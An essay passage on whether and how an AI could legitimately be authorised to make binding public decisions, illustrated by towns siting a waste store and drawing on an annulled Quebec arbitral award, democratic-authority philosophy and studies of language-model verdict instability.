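A Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award for overreliance on AI. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* recounts that Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation for adults, had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in retroactive payments from Quebec's public health authority. An agreement required written notice of such disagreements within 90 days, and the notice came nearly three years late. The arbitrator held that the deadline was valid and dismissed the claim.

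In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The arbitrator had cited one article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. According to lawyer Barry Sookman's (2026) translation of passages from the ruling, the court concluded on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

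The court's main ground was that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own judgement, so the arbitrator had breached the agreed procedure. Article V also lists such a breach among its grounds. The court did not decide that the arbitrator was wrong about the deadline. The fake sources were a clear mistake in Raz's sense, since the court could look them up without deciding whether the 90-day limit was fair.

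The fake citations were also the main evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. If the model had cited five real cases, the parties would have lost as much of his judgement, and they would probably never have known. The decision therefore protects people from careless delegation much better than from careful delegation. The court also said that not every use of AI or mistaken citation should void an award, and that a minor use might not matter.

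According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, an earlier American challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, was the first court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role.

The Canadian court's main argument would not stop parties from openly choosing an AI. The losing side there had agreed to be judged by a particular lawyer and got something else. If the four councils name a model in their agreement and the model decides, they get what they agreed to. But the law may still prevent this. French law, for instance, lets only natural persons arbitrate domestic disputes.

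The court also gave broader reasons for caution. It worried that people would lose trust in justice if a machine seemed to be deciding, which is plausible given the survey evidence. It also said that computer programs can't exercise discretion because they follow programmed logic to a predetermined result, but that describes a formula better than a language model. Du's models exercised a good deal of discretion, in ways nobody could predict.

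### Judges and arbitrators who refuse to hand over the decision

Most official rules now allow AI to help with a case but not to decide it. On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations for AI in courts. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls them the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted uses from prohibited ones. The draft would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make the human decision-maker solely accountable. A month later, the same court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material that an AI had made up. Quebec's courts have since issued guidelines that treat judging as a fundamentally human responsibility, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

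Many arbitrators think they should not delegate the decision itself to an AI. Oliver Armas, who heads international arbitration at the law firm Hogan Lovells, told a panel in August 2026 that a tribunal could properly use AI "for everything except literally the decision-making", because the parties pay arbitrators to decide (reported in Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026, *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms*). Ng Jern-Fei, a barrister on the same panel, said the underlying problem was whether the arbitrator had delegated a task that was properly his own to someone or something else.

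These objections are strong against a judge or arbitrator who passes the work to an AI, but weaker against parties who appoint an AI directly. A judge can't give away a power that the public gave her, whereas two companies that want a machine to settle a dispute over a roof are deciding what happens to their own money. Armas is right that people who pay for his judgement should get it, but that doesn't mean they have to choose his judgement over an AI's. Arbitrators also have an interest in keeping the work, though their objections may still be right.

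Helping an arbitrator is also hard to distinguish from deciding the case. *Beyond the Courtroom* cites a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case in which 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI-assisted calculations of damages, costs and interest, and 66% supported using AI to summarise submissions. Some practitioners objected to the summaries. Their objection is reasonable, because an arbitrator who reads only a summary may never learn about an argument the AI left out.

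### Making the AI choose between offers

Parties can also limit an arbitrator's discretion by restricting the possible decisions. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must pick one without changing it. This is often called baseball arbitration because Major League Baseball has used it for players' salaries since the 1970s. JAMS, an American arbitration provider, offers it as an option in its rules for disputes about AI systems.

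The usual argument for it is that ordinary arbitrators tend to split the difference, so both sides exaggerate. If the arbitrator has to choose one offer, an extreme offer is likely to lose. Suppose the towns have chosen a site, and an AI must settle how much the other three will pay the host each year. The host offers a higher sum *a*, the others offer a lower sum *b*, and the AI picks whichever is closer to the sum it considers fair. It will pick *b* if its own figure is below the midpoint of the two offers. If *F* is the probability of that, the expected payment is:

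*bF* + *a*(1 − *F*)

The host wants to maximize this. Raising *a* brings in more money if the AI picks the host's offer, but makes the AI less likely to pick it. The other towns face the opposite trade-off. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in 1983 that if both sides have the same beliefs about the AI and care only about the average payment, their best offers are equally far from the median of the AI's likely figures. The gap between the offers is 1/*f*, where *f* is the probability density at that median. If the likely figures follow a bell curve, the gap is about 2.5 standard deviations.

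If the towns expect a figure of around €2 million, with a standard deviation of €400,000, the offers should be about €1.5 million and €2.5 million. If the standard deviation is only €40,000, they should be about €1.95 million and €2.05 million. So a more predictable AI brings the offers closer together, and the sides may settle without a ruling.

But this also means the AI can keep much of its influence, because its idea of fairness can shape what people propose. If both sides could predict its figure exactly, they would both offer that figure, and the AI would have determined the payment even though it could only choose between their offers. The format does reliably prevent the AI from imposing terms that nobody proposed, such as a payment ten times larger than the host asked for.

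The choice of site is harder to fit into this format. If each council may name any site, it will name one in another council's area, and the AI will still have to choose a town. The councils could instead submit whole packages, each with a site, a payment to the host and a route for the lorries. A council that wanted another town to take the store would then have to offer that town decent terms. If every package was bad, the AI would have to choose a bad one, so it would be sensible to let it reject them all and ask the councils for new ones.

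### People who never agreed

All of this assumes that the people bound by an award agreed to the arbitration, but a collective decision also binds people who didn't. The four councils may sign an agreement, but a resident of the losing town may have voted against her councillors or moved in after they signed, and the store will still be there for her grandchildren, who had no say. A village downstream may not have a council that is party to the agreement.

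Arbitration sometimes relies on indirect consent too. In the Quebec case, a representative association had signed the main agreement on the care provider's behalf, much as a council would sign for its residents. But the provider itself later made two further agreements with the health authority, and it was a business that dealt regularly with the other side. A resident who learns from the newspaper that an AI has chosen her town has a much weaker connection to the agreement.

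Rules that suit two companies can also be wrong for a public decision. The American Arbitration Association promises to keep everything about a case confidential. That is reasonable for a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but residents living beside the store would have a right to read the submissions and the award. Review also matters more for a council than for a company risking its own money, because the council's mistake could affect other people's drinking water.

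An arbitration agreement could therefore oblige the councils to obey an AI, because they had promised to. But their right to make that promise for everybody else would have to come from the residents or from the law under which the councils govern.

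## If an AI decides better than people do, who must still authorise it?

The councils can promise to obey an AI on their residents' behalf only if somebody has given them the power to do so. Suppose engineers test the AI on a hundred old siting disputes, and it picks better sites than the councils and ministries did at the time. Some people will say that this record gives the AI all the authority it needs, and that asking the residents only risks a worse decision.

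### Right, but not the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) agrees that the quality of decisions matters. He argues that if fairness were enough, a coin flip could replace an election. Hardly anyone would accept this, probably because we expect decisions based on people's opinions to be at least a little better than random ones.

Even when the quality of decisions matters, deciding better than others does not by itself give anyone the right to decide. Estlund calls the mistake of assuming it does the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, an AI that has found the best site for the waste store still needs authorisation to choose it.

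Estlund holds that authority needs a justification that people could accept from every qualified point of view. Even if one religion were true and its followers knew best how everyone should live, they wouldn't be entitled to rule the rest of us, because we could reasonably doubt that they are the experts. An objection has no moral weight if it comes from a disqualified point of view, such as that of somebody who thinks his race should rule the others. But a point of view can be qualified without being true, so experts can't dismiss an objection just because they are right.

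As with Raz's test, a good record would support the AI's claim to authority on geology but not on fairness. After enough successes, it would be hard to reasonably doubt its judgment about the rock. But a resident can think, without being crazy or vicious, that past burdens such as the landfill shouldn't count, and she can reasonably deny that an AI that counts them knows better than she does.

Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A proper verdict binds the jailer and the would-be avenger even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at telling the guilty from the innocent. He thinks democratic laws can likewise bind people who rightly consider them unjust, within limits. Democracy has to beat chance and be the best of the procedures that all qualified points of view could accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure of all. He conjectures that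 no undemocratic procedure could meet this standard, though he wrote long before an AI could read both sides' arguments and give a verdict with reasons.

*Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without relying on any such acceptability requirement. It claims that an expert's authority has to make up for some weakness in the people who obey, so that authority fails if much the same weakness affects their decision to obey. A council that can't judge geology may be nearly as bad at judging which AI is good at geology. A public test on old cases would help, unless the council needed another expert to interpret the results.

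### Landru

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) starts from Guerrero's case for legislatures of randomly chosen citizens. Guerrero expects them to govern better than elected politicians and to be more responsive, so that policy more closely follows what people want. Slater grants both claims, then imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*.

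Landru learns what everyone wants from surveys and social media, and it drafts policies that people agree are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians start to copy its drafts. When a politician departs from its advice and things go badly, the outraged public votes in a referendum to let Landru make every policy decision from then on.

The argument for Landru has three steps:

1. We should choose a system of lawmaking by how responsive it is and how well it governs.
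2. Landru does better on both counts than elected politicians or randomly chosen citizens, because it can hear from the whole population, weigh everyone's views equally and change a policy at once.
3. So we should let Landru make the laws.

Slater accepts the second step for the sake of argument and rejects the first, which he admits is simpler than anything Guerrero says. Landru's laws are good, and people would want them if they were fully informed. So if something is still wrong with the laws, it can't be their content. Slater argues that they lack the citizens' authorisation.

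Slater compares this to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can rightly feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture a week later. He thinks authorisation matters because we value autonomy. He borrows the philosopher Ben Colburn's idea that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision, in a way that makes them responsible for how their lives go. Slater thinks groups can be autonomous in much the same sense.

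Authorisation must therefore be regular, because a single choice can't supply autonomy, which is a feature of a whole life or a long stretch of history. It must also be informed, because people can't be responsible for policies they know nothing about. So the public needs access to the AI's reasons, though Slater thinks it is enough if some people understand them and can explain them to the rest.

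The furniture example gets weaker when Slater changes it to resemble Landru more closely. If the employer has told her assistant to make such decisions, the assistant doesn't wrong her by making them. He says she may still feel that something is missing. Perhaps, but many people hire an assistant because they want to be less involved, and the towns would turn to an AI because they had tried to decide for themselves and failed.

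Slater's remedy, a public vote on the AI's proposal before it takes effect, doesn't suit the towns either. Like a referendum on an assembly's choice, it would let three towns outvote the fourth. It would also make the AI's choice only a recommendation. The towns would have to vote earlier, on whether to use the AI and on what terms, while any of them could still turn out to be the loser. That is weaker authorisation than Slater wants for a whole government, but it may be enough for one decision, since the residents would still elect their councils and run the rest of their affairs.

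### One vote in fifty years

Slater considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He says the public's role can't be one-off or occasional, but he doesn't say how often would be enough.

Fifty years between votes is surely too long. A seventeen-year-old too young for one vote would be 67 at the next, and forty years after a vote, nobody under 58 would have taken part in it. Later votes would also be less informed than the first, because people who had lived under Landru all their lives would have little idea how to make laws without it. A "no" might mean returning to a parliament whose last members had died.

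Still, Americans live under a constitution that nobody alive voted to adopt, and few people think this alone makes it illegitimate. They can amend it, at least in principle, and they elect the people who govern under it. So the time between votes may matter less than whether people can reopen the question sooner. Landru would be much less worrying if people voted on its rule every fifty years and had the right to call a vote earlier.

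Even if 60% of a town's voters recently approved the AI, it isn't obvious why this binds the other 40%, or a family that moves in next year, since they haven't consented. Estlund points out that most people have never consented to their own government either. John Locke thought they consented by enjoying its benefits, but people can do that without realising they are agreeing to anything, and Estlund denies that anyone can consent by accident.

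He offers what he calls normative consent instead. Suppose a friend who has recently helped you a great deal asks you to help clean his garage under his direction, and refusing would be wrong. Estlund doesn't see how a wrongful refusal could release you. Your friend can't force you to come, but you have a duty to do as he asks, just as if you had agreed. Estlund (2009) applies this to politics in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He aims to show first that people can't escape authority by wrongly refusing it, and then that it would be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent democracy, as it would be wrong to refuse that of a decent jury system.

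In the towns' case, this argument works only in part. All the residents produce waste, and it has to go somewhere, so a resident who rejected every fair way of choosing a site would probably be acting wrongly. But she could reject the AI without acting wrongly if she were willing to accept a lottery or a citizens' assembly. So she has a duty to accept some fair procedure, and a vote can settle which one. If she loses that vote, she is in roughly the same position as someone who must pay a tax she voted against. The same goes for the family that moves in later. This seems the most promising account of how one vote could bind later dissenters, though it works only if the AI was a reasonable option to put on the ballot.

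*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent cannot establish political authority, and that if it could, it would bind us to whichever procedure best solved the underlying moral problem, which might not be democracy. A very good AI makes this objection more pressing. If the AI is the only decider that reliably keeps waste out of the drinking water, then refusing it may be wrong after all. Estlund could reply that people may refuse an authority whose superiority they can reasonably doubt. That reply gets weaker on the question of which sites are safe as more boreholes confirm the AI's judgements, but it remains just as strong on the question of which town has done its share.

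### A process that nobody can follow

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) are enthusiastic about AI that gathers thousands of people's opinions and shows a society what its members think. They would use its summaries to guide decisions, but they call binding use of them "profoundly disempowering".

They admit that voting isn't a neutral way of finding out what people want. Suppose four voters rank option A above B above C, two rank B above C above A, and one ranks C above B above A. If each person votes for one option, A wins with four votes out of seven. But if each person gives two points to their top choice and one to their second, B beats A by nine points to eight. If the result depends on the method, it isn't immediately clear why an AI would be a worse method.

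One answer is that everyone can see how voting works and knows that everyone else can too. "One person, one vote" makes political equality visible. A language model turns people's words into a result by a process nobody can follow, so Revel and Pénigaud doubt that anyone can give informed consent to it. They also argue that citizens should have equal control over collective decisions, and that nobody can check whether a model gave each contribution equal weight.

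Revel and Pénigaud's third objection is that a model can't answer for what it does. An official or a judge holds principles that mean something to her, so people know what to expect and can blame her if she betrays those principles. A model produces a plausible justification for almost any choice. They accept that people also make excuses, but they distinguish a person who deceives herself from a system that generates a likely string of words.

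These objections are stronger against Landru than against a narrow delegation. Residents can understand which question they are handing over, to which model and under which rule, even if they can't follow the model's arithmetic. Nobody outside the jury room can follow a jury's discussion either. If the towns write the rule themselves, anyone can check the result against it. But if they leave the rule to the model, the complaint that residents can't know what to expect is a good one, because the models Du tested sometimes changed their choice when the request stayed the same.

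However, no written rule would make the model answerable. Somebody else has to answer for it, most naturally the councils that appointed it and can dismiss it. We normally authorise people on conditions and withdraw the authority if they do badly. Revel and Pénigaud's most troubling point is that if everybody believes an AI is far wiser than any human, nobody will feel qualified to say that it has done badly. The residents would keep the right to dismiss it but might never dare to use it.

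Danaher raised a similar worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He distinguishes hiddenness, the concern that algorithms gather data about us secretly, from opacity, the concern that we can't understand how they reach their results. He thinks opacity is at least as serious and had received much less attention. He models his argument on one that Estlund set out in order to reject. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, and some people are better at finding them, we seem to have a reason to put those people in charge. Danaher observes that the same reasoning favours algorithms. He thinks legitimacy also depends on how a procedure treats people, so a system could decide very well and still shut people out.

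Keeping a human involved may not help much. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones between systems that act only on a human command, systems that act alone but let a human override them, and systems that act with no human oversight. If the system's reasons are too complex for anybody to understand, an official with the power to override it has little basis for doing so. Danaher thinks it would be wrong to give up the benefits of such systems, but he doubts that we can adapt to them satisfactorily.

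Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't enough to make a government illegitimate. A secretive minister does wrong because her secrecy leads her to violate her duties to the public and the public's rights against her. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, at least not in the same sense, so Volkov concludes that critics need a different argument. This seems right about the algorithm, but the councils would still owe their residents reasons for where the store goes if they handed the choice to an algorithm with no duties of its own.

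### Decisions that people owe to each other

Susienka's argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* applies even to an AI that is accurate, unbiased and easy to understand. She argues that some people owe others a decision because of their role, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient, and she thinks citizens have similar responsibilities to one another. When the stakes are high, somebody has to grasp what the decision will do to a particular person's life and take responsibility for it, which she calls bearing the moral weight. If nobody does, the person affected does not receive what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are people.

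On Susienka's account, a defendant who gets a life sentence from an AI has a complaint even if every human judge would have passed the same sentence. The judge who reads out the AI's sentence loses something too, because she no longer practises judgement. Having a human check the output may not solve this. Susienka cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this role can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control and seldom overrule.

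The argument may also rule out lotteries, since nobody bears the moral weight of the selection within one. When the United States drew birthdays from a glass jar in 1969, no official looked at each young man's life and decided that he should go to war. If that was acceptable at all, it was because other people had taken responsibility for holding the draw. The towns could say the same about choosing an AI. But unlike a lottery draw, an AI's verdict reads like a judgement that this town, with its school and its river, ought to bear the burden, even though no person may ever have made that judgement.

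The councillors could at least read the AI's reasons, go to the losing town and defend the decision in person. But if they are free to reject the decision, the AI is only an adviser, and if they aren't, the visit may be little more than a courtesy. Susienka doesn't think human decisions should always take priority. She wouldn't stop someone whom human judges have repeatedly treated unfairly from choosing an AI instead. She wants the public to discuss when people should have a right to a human decision, and expects the list to include decisions about liberty, health and close relationships. Siting a waste store is a borderline case, because it concerns a town rather than one person, but the people living next to it may well feel that it concerns their health.

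### An ideal politician and the ones we already obey

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman sets aside the faults of current AI and asks what would be wrong with a flawless one. He imagines an "algocrat" that has studied everything people have digitised, corrects for the biases in it, and rules by its own judgement about justice and the common good. It considers what citizens want but can disregard preferences that are cruel or confused.

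The algocrat undermines two standard defences of democracy. Some philosophers value democracy for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. If the algocrat reliably produced better results, Lechterman argues, they would have to say we were morally obliged to let it rule. Others value democracy because giving some people more power than others treats the rest as less wise or less important. But the algocrat isn't a member of society and wouldn't live among us or expect privileges, so its rule wouldn't rank any citizen above another.

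The remaining defence is that we would feel alienated from a world we hadn't made ourselves, however well it suited us. This is close to Slater's appeal to autonomy. Lechterman isn't sure how strong this defence is, and suspects many people would accept the alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

People might be right to hand decisions to an AI that decides better than they do. But that is a reason to ask them, so it supports authorisation more than it undermines it. A poll isn't enough, because people can only authorise something if they know their answer will take effect. Lechterman mentions a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, and more than 75% of Chinese respondents, supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The respondents didn't know which politicians would go or what would replace them, and their answers weren't going to change anything.

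Defenders of AI can also point out that voters already defer to institutions they hardly understand. They don't vote on interest rates or court verdicts. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, calls this a "paradigm of deference", but he sees it as a danger. He thinks we are so used to leaving decisions to officials and specialists that we are likely to leave them to AI without noticing. In the Netherlands, the government monitored welfare benefits with automated systems and little human involvement. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, and the scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. Better explanations wouldn't satisfy Sorota, because a decision that is explained to people is still imposed on them.

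The comparison with central banks refutes the version of Slater's view in which citizens must authorise every important decision themselves, because almost no modern government would meet that standard. It doesn't refute a more modest version, in which citizens authorise the institution and keep the means to change it. Legislatures set central banks' aims and can rewrite them, governors serve fixed terms, and higher courts can overturn a judge's ruling. Landru's citizens have got rid of their politicians, so nobody is left who could change its instructions. An AI with a narrow task and a council with authority over it would be much more like a central bank.

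### Consent, public reason and the vote

Unlike Lechterman's algocrat, every real AI has an owner. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, therefore look for the people who hold power through an automated system, including those who design it. They cite COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When courts began to use it, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over who stayed in jail, which previously only the state had. The company that supplies the towns' AI would likewise gain influence over where the waste goes. The councils may already have a legal right to choose the site, but this doesn't automatically give the company a right to help.

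Stone and Mittelstadt complain that most writers on the subject ask how well automated systems exercise power, and for what purpose, but neglect who is entitled to hold it. You may care about your impulsive friend, be much better with money than he is, and have an excellent record as an investor, but none of that entitles you to manage his savings. Stone and Mittelstadt test three things that might entitle somebody to run an automated system.

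Consent is valid if people are informed and have reasonable alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated systems often fail both conditions, because people don't know how the system works, or even that somebody is using it, and can't go elsewhere. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to be subject to a system they never really agreed to. The four councils could give valid consent, since each could refuse. A resident could refuse only by moving away, and the residents who couldn't afford to move would have the least choice.

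Public reason, an idea from Rawls, requires those in power to justify the basic rules of a society by reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this for constitutions but not for the details of an automated system. Reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may keep in jail to avoid releasing one dangerous one, and shared principles don't determine the number. In the towns' case, they don't determine how much an existing landfill should count either. Estlund's requirement partly avoids this difficulty because it applies to the procedure. The residents might all accept a procedure for deciding how much the landfill should count, even if they never agree on the answer.

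Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov reached a related conclusion in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). They examined three ways of giving an AI moral standards: surveying public opinion, training the AI on human ratings of its answers, and training it to follow written principles. They argued that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree with a morally controversial output a good reason to accept it. Those people have no particular reason to think the raters or drafters know more about morality, and no political reason to defer to them. A resident of the landfill town could raise this objection to any model the councils bought, though she would have less to complain about if the model applied a rule her own town had voted for.

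That leaves democratic authorisation, about which Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic. Its purpose is to give everyone equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. They don't think this requires citizens to take technical decisions. Parliaments, for example, authorise insurance companies by setting capital requirements and banning discrimination, but leave the companies to work out each premium. The influence doesn't have to be perfectly equal either, because on their view legitimacy comes in degrees. A vote in which rich residents have somewhat more influence can still give an AI some of the authority it needs.

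### What the towns would have to vote on

A ballot that asked only "Should an AI decide?" would authorise very little. It would also need to specify which question the AI will settle, which rule it will apply, which model and company will do the work, and what happens if people vote no. If a no vote leads to another ten years of argument, voters have hardly any choice, whereas if it leads to a lottery among the safe sites, a yes vote means that they prefer the AI.

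Each town should vote separately, so that three of them can't impose the AI on the fourth. They should vote before anybody can guess what the AI will decide. Once the AI starts work, no town should be able to withdraw alone unless somebody has broken the terms, because otherwise any town that lost would withdraw.

The AI's authority should end once it has named a site. Slater is right to want regular renewal for a government, but renewal does nothing for people who already live next to the store, so when nobody can undo a choice, the care has to be taken before the vote. If the councils wanted to keep using the AI for depots and bus routes, they should give it a fixed term, perhaps the same as their own, after which its authority would lapse unless the residents renewed it. Stone and Mittelstadt note that people grow reluctant to question an institution once it is part of their daily lives.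 A fixed term would require the AI's supporters to make their case again, instead of leaving its opponents to overcome that reluctance.

A new model should need a new vote, or at least a new decision by the councils, for the same reason that a retiring arbitrator can't send a colleague instead. The councils would also have to keep another procedure in working order, for instance by letting an assembly settle every fifth case. Otherwise, by the time the residents voted to dismiss the AI, people might no longer know how to decide cases without it.

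None of this helps the village downstream, which has no vote in any of the four towns, or children who will live near the store for most of their lives. The towns can't authorise an AI on behalf of people they don't represent. Only a body that also answers to the village, such as a regional or national legislature, could do that. It would have to set safety limits that no local vote could relax.

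## How predictable must an AI's decisions be?

Before residents vote on whether to use an AI, they have a strong claim to know which rule it will apply, but it may be better if nobody can predict which town it will choose.

### The rule and the outcome

Everyone knows the rule of a lottery, though not its outcome. People can accept that uncertainty because the towns have fixed the odds in advance, anyone can count the balls, and nothing a council does will change its chances. An arbitrator's rule is only partly known. The agreement lists the factors she must consider, and a good lawyer can use her past awards to judge how she weighs them and estimate the result. The remaining uncertainty is tolerable because it comes from open questions in the case, which the parties can argue about and the arbitrator must address in her award.

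Some uncertainty about the outcome is useful. If the rule is exact and the facts are public, every council can work out the result beforehand. It can then change the facts, as in Elster's worry about people exploiting what they know, or vote against the procedure because it can see that it will lose. So the towns should know the rule before they vote, but not the result. The simplest way to do this is to agree on the rule before commissioning the surveys, though some facts, such as which town is smallest, will already be known.

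*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, draws on Creel and Hellman to give two reasons why knowing the rule matters. First, an inconsistent decider treats similar people differently, and nobody can plan around its decisions. Second, a consistent decider can still be arbitrary if its rule has no good reason behind it, like a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. An AI's decisions might likewise be consistent but based on something irrelevant.

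A very exact rule also has problems. The same chapter describes a system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A language model reading the whole file would probably have detected the amputation. This is a reason to leave the AI some room for judgment, even though that makes its decisions harder to predict.

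An AI can be more predictable than a person when the rule is clear. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports experiments described by the law professor Eric Posner. Asked to decide which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and correctly. Posner suggested that this might also be a weakness, since the models ignored features of a case that influenced the judges. Much of the towns' dispute, however, has no clear rule.

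### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely word. Even then, it can give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), traced this mainly to the changing load on the servers. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size slightly affects how the arithmetic is rounded. This can change a word, which can then change the rest of the model's argument. In principle, server load could therefore affect which town gets the waste store.

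The verdict can also depend on how a clerk presents the case and which model decides it, though neither has anything to do with which site is best. The clerk has to put one council's submission first and decide where the instructions go. The company may replace the model with a newer version, or the towns may choose a different company's model.

When an arbitrator's decision is hard to predict, the parties can at least argue about whatever makes it uncertain. They can't do that if an AI's decision is uncertain because it depends on the order of the paperwork.

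### How often irrelevant details change a verdict

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on hard cases, using summaries of 500 American appeals on which the judges had split two to one. Each model received each case 20 times, in identical words and at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

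Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody case by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. Unlike Shull, someone who relies on a model may not realize that the decision depends on chance.

Changing how a case is presented can affect a model's decision more than repeating the request does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. They gave the posts to four models, varying the presentation but not the quarrel itself.

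| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed a sentence, or added or altered a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Added a short cue, such as a claim that others took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Moved the instructions to a different part of the request | 22.5% |
| Asked for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Retold the story from another point of view | 24.3% |

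The models gave inconsistent verdicts in about 8% of cases when the same text was run three times, so the trivial edits had no more effect than random variation. The other figures are harder to justify, although a cue about what other people think could count as evidence. Two councils with equally good cases might get different results because one wrote "we" and the other wrote "the town".

The order of the arguments can also decide a case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argued legal disputes before AI judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. This was almost always substantially more than the judges' decisions varied when they had no arguments to read.

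*Prompting from the bench* (2025) found a similar effect from rewording the question when it tested 15 models on 138 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question, at least one rewording produced the opposite answer. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) asked 16 models whether people in a moral dilemma "should" or "should not" do something. Agreement between models fell from 73% with "should" to 59% with "should not", and setting the temperature to zero did not make the models less sensitive to the wording.

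Newer models are steadier in some respects. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff had models choose the better of two answers to a question. On ordinary user questions, five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time when a request was repeated. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 21 and 37 for two older models. But the new models were no less sensitive to emotional tone, so an angry submission might still get a different result from a calm one that made the same points. Choosing between two chatbot answers is also much easier than choosing between two towns.

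The instability is concentrated in close cases, so averages understate it there. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two models changed their verdict about 14% of the time on average when they repeated a comparison. On many questions they never changed it, while on others their verdicts were close to random. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models likewise changed 54% of their verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9% of those that blamed the other party. The towns would not need an AI to decide an easy case, so the figures for close cases are the relevant ones.

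People are inconsistent too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites research showing that human moral judgments shift with the order and wording of a question, and says it remains unsettled whether models are worse. The towns can have an AI decide the same case a hundred times with no memory of its earlier decisions, which they can't do with a human arbitrator. They can therefore measure how much the AI's verdict depends on irrelevant details, and they have little excuse for not doing so.

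### Choosing a model means choosing a morality

Different models can also consistently disagree with one another. Engel reports an experiment with Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama on three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In the first, a bystander can pull a lever to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge. In the third, doctors can save five patients by sacrificing one who would otherwise survive.

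All four models were more willing than human participants to pull the lever. In the other two dilemmas, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three were quite willing. The towns face a milder conflict of the same kind, between minimizing total harm and minimizing the harm to whoever is harmed most, and their choice of model might decide the outcome.

They could try to settle it themselves by telling the model which moral view to follow. The researchers told each model to reason from duty (the view that some acts are wrong even if they save more lives), as a utilitarian, or by balancing the two. Gemini followed the instructions fairly well and Mistral responded to some extent. Llama hardly changed its answers, and it was difficult to persuade Claude that it could decide on utilitarian grounds.

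An instruction that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 moral dilemmas to three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer than GPT-4 but often refused to decide. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers and practically ignored the instruction to reason from duty. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction closely, but did not balance duty against utilitarian reasoning when asked to. These models are old now, and current ones may follow such instructions better.

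Du's models, by contrast, made no mistakes when the rule was to add up ratings. "Choose the safe site with the lowest total harm, using these figures" is therefore a much safer instruction than "be a utilitarian". Producing the figures is then the hard part, and the towns would have to agree on them too.

### Seventy wordings out of a hundred

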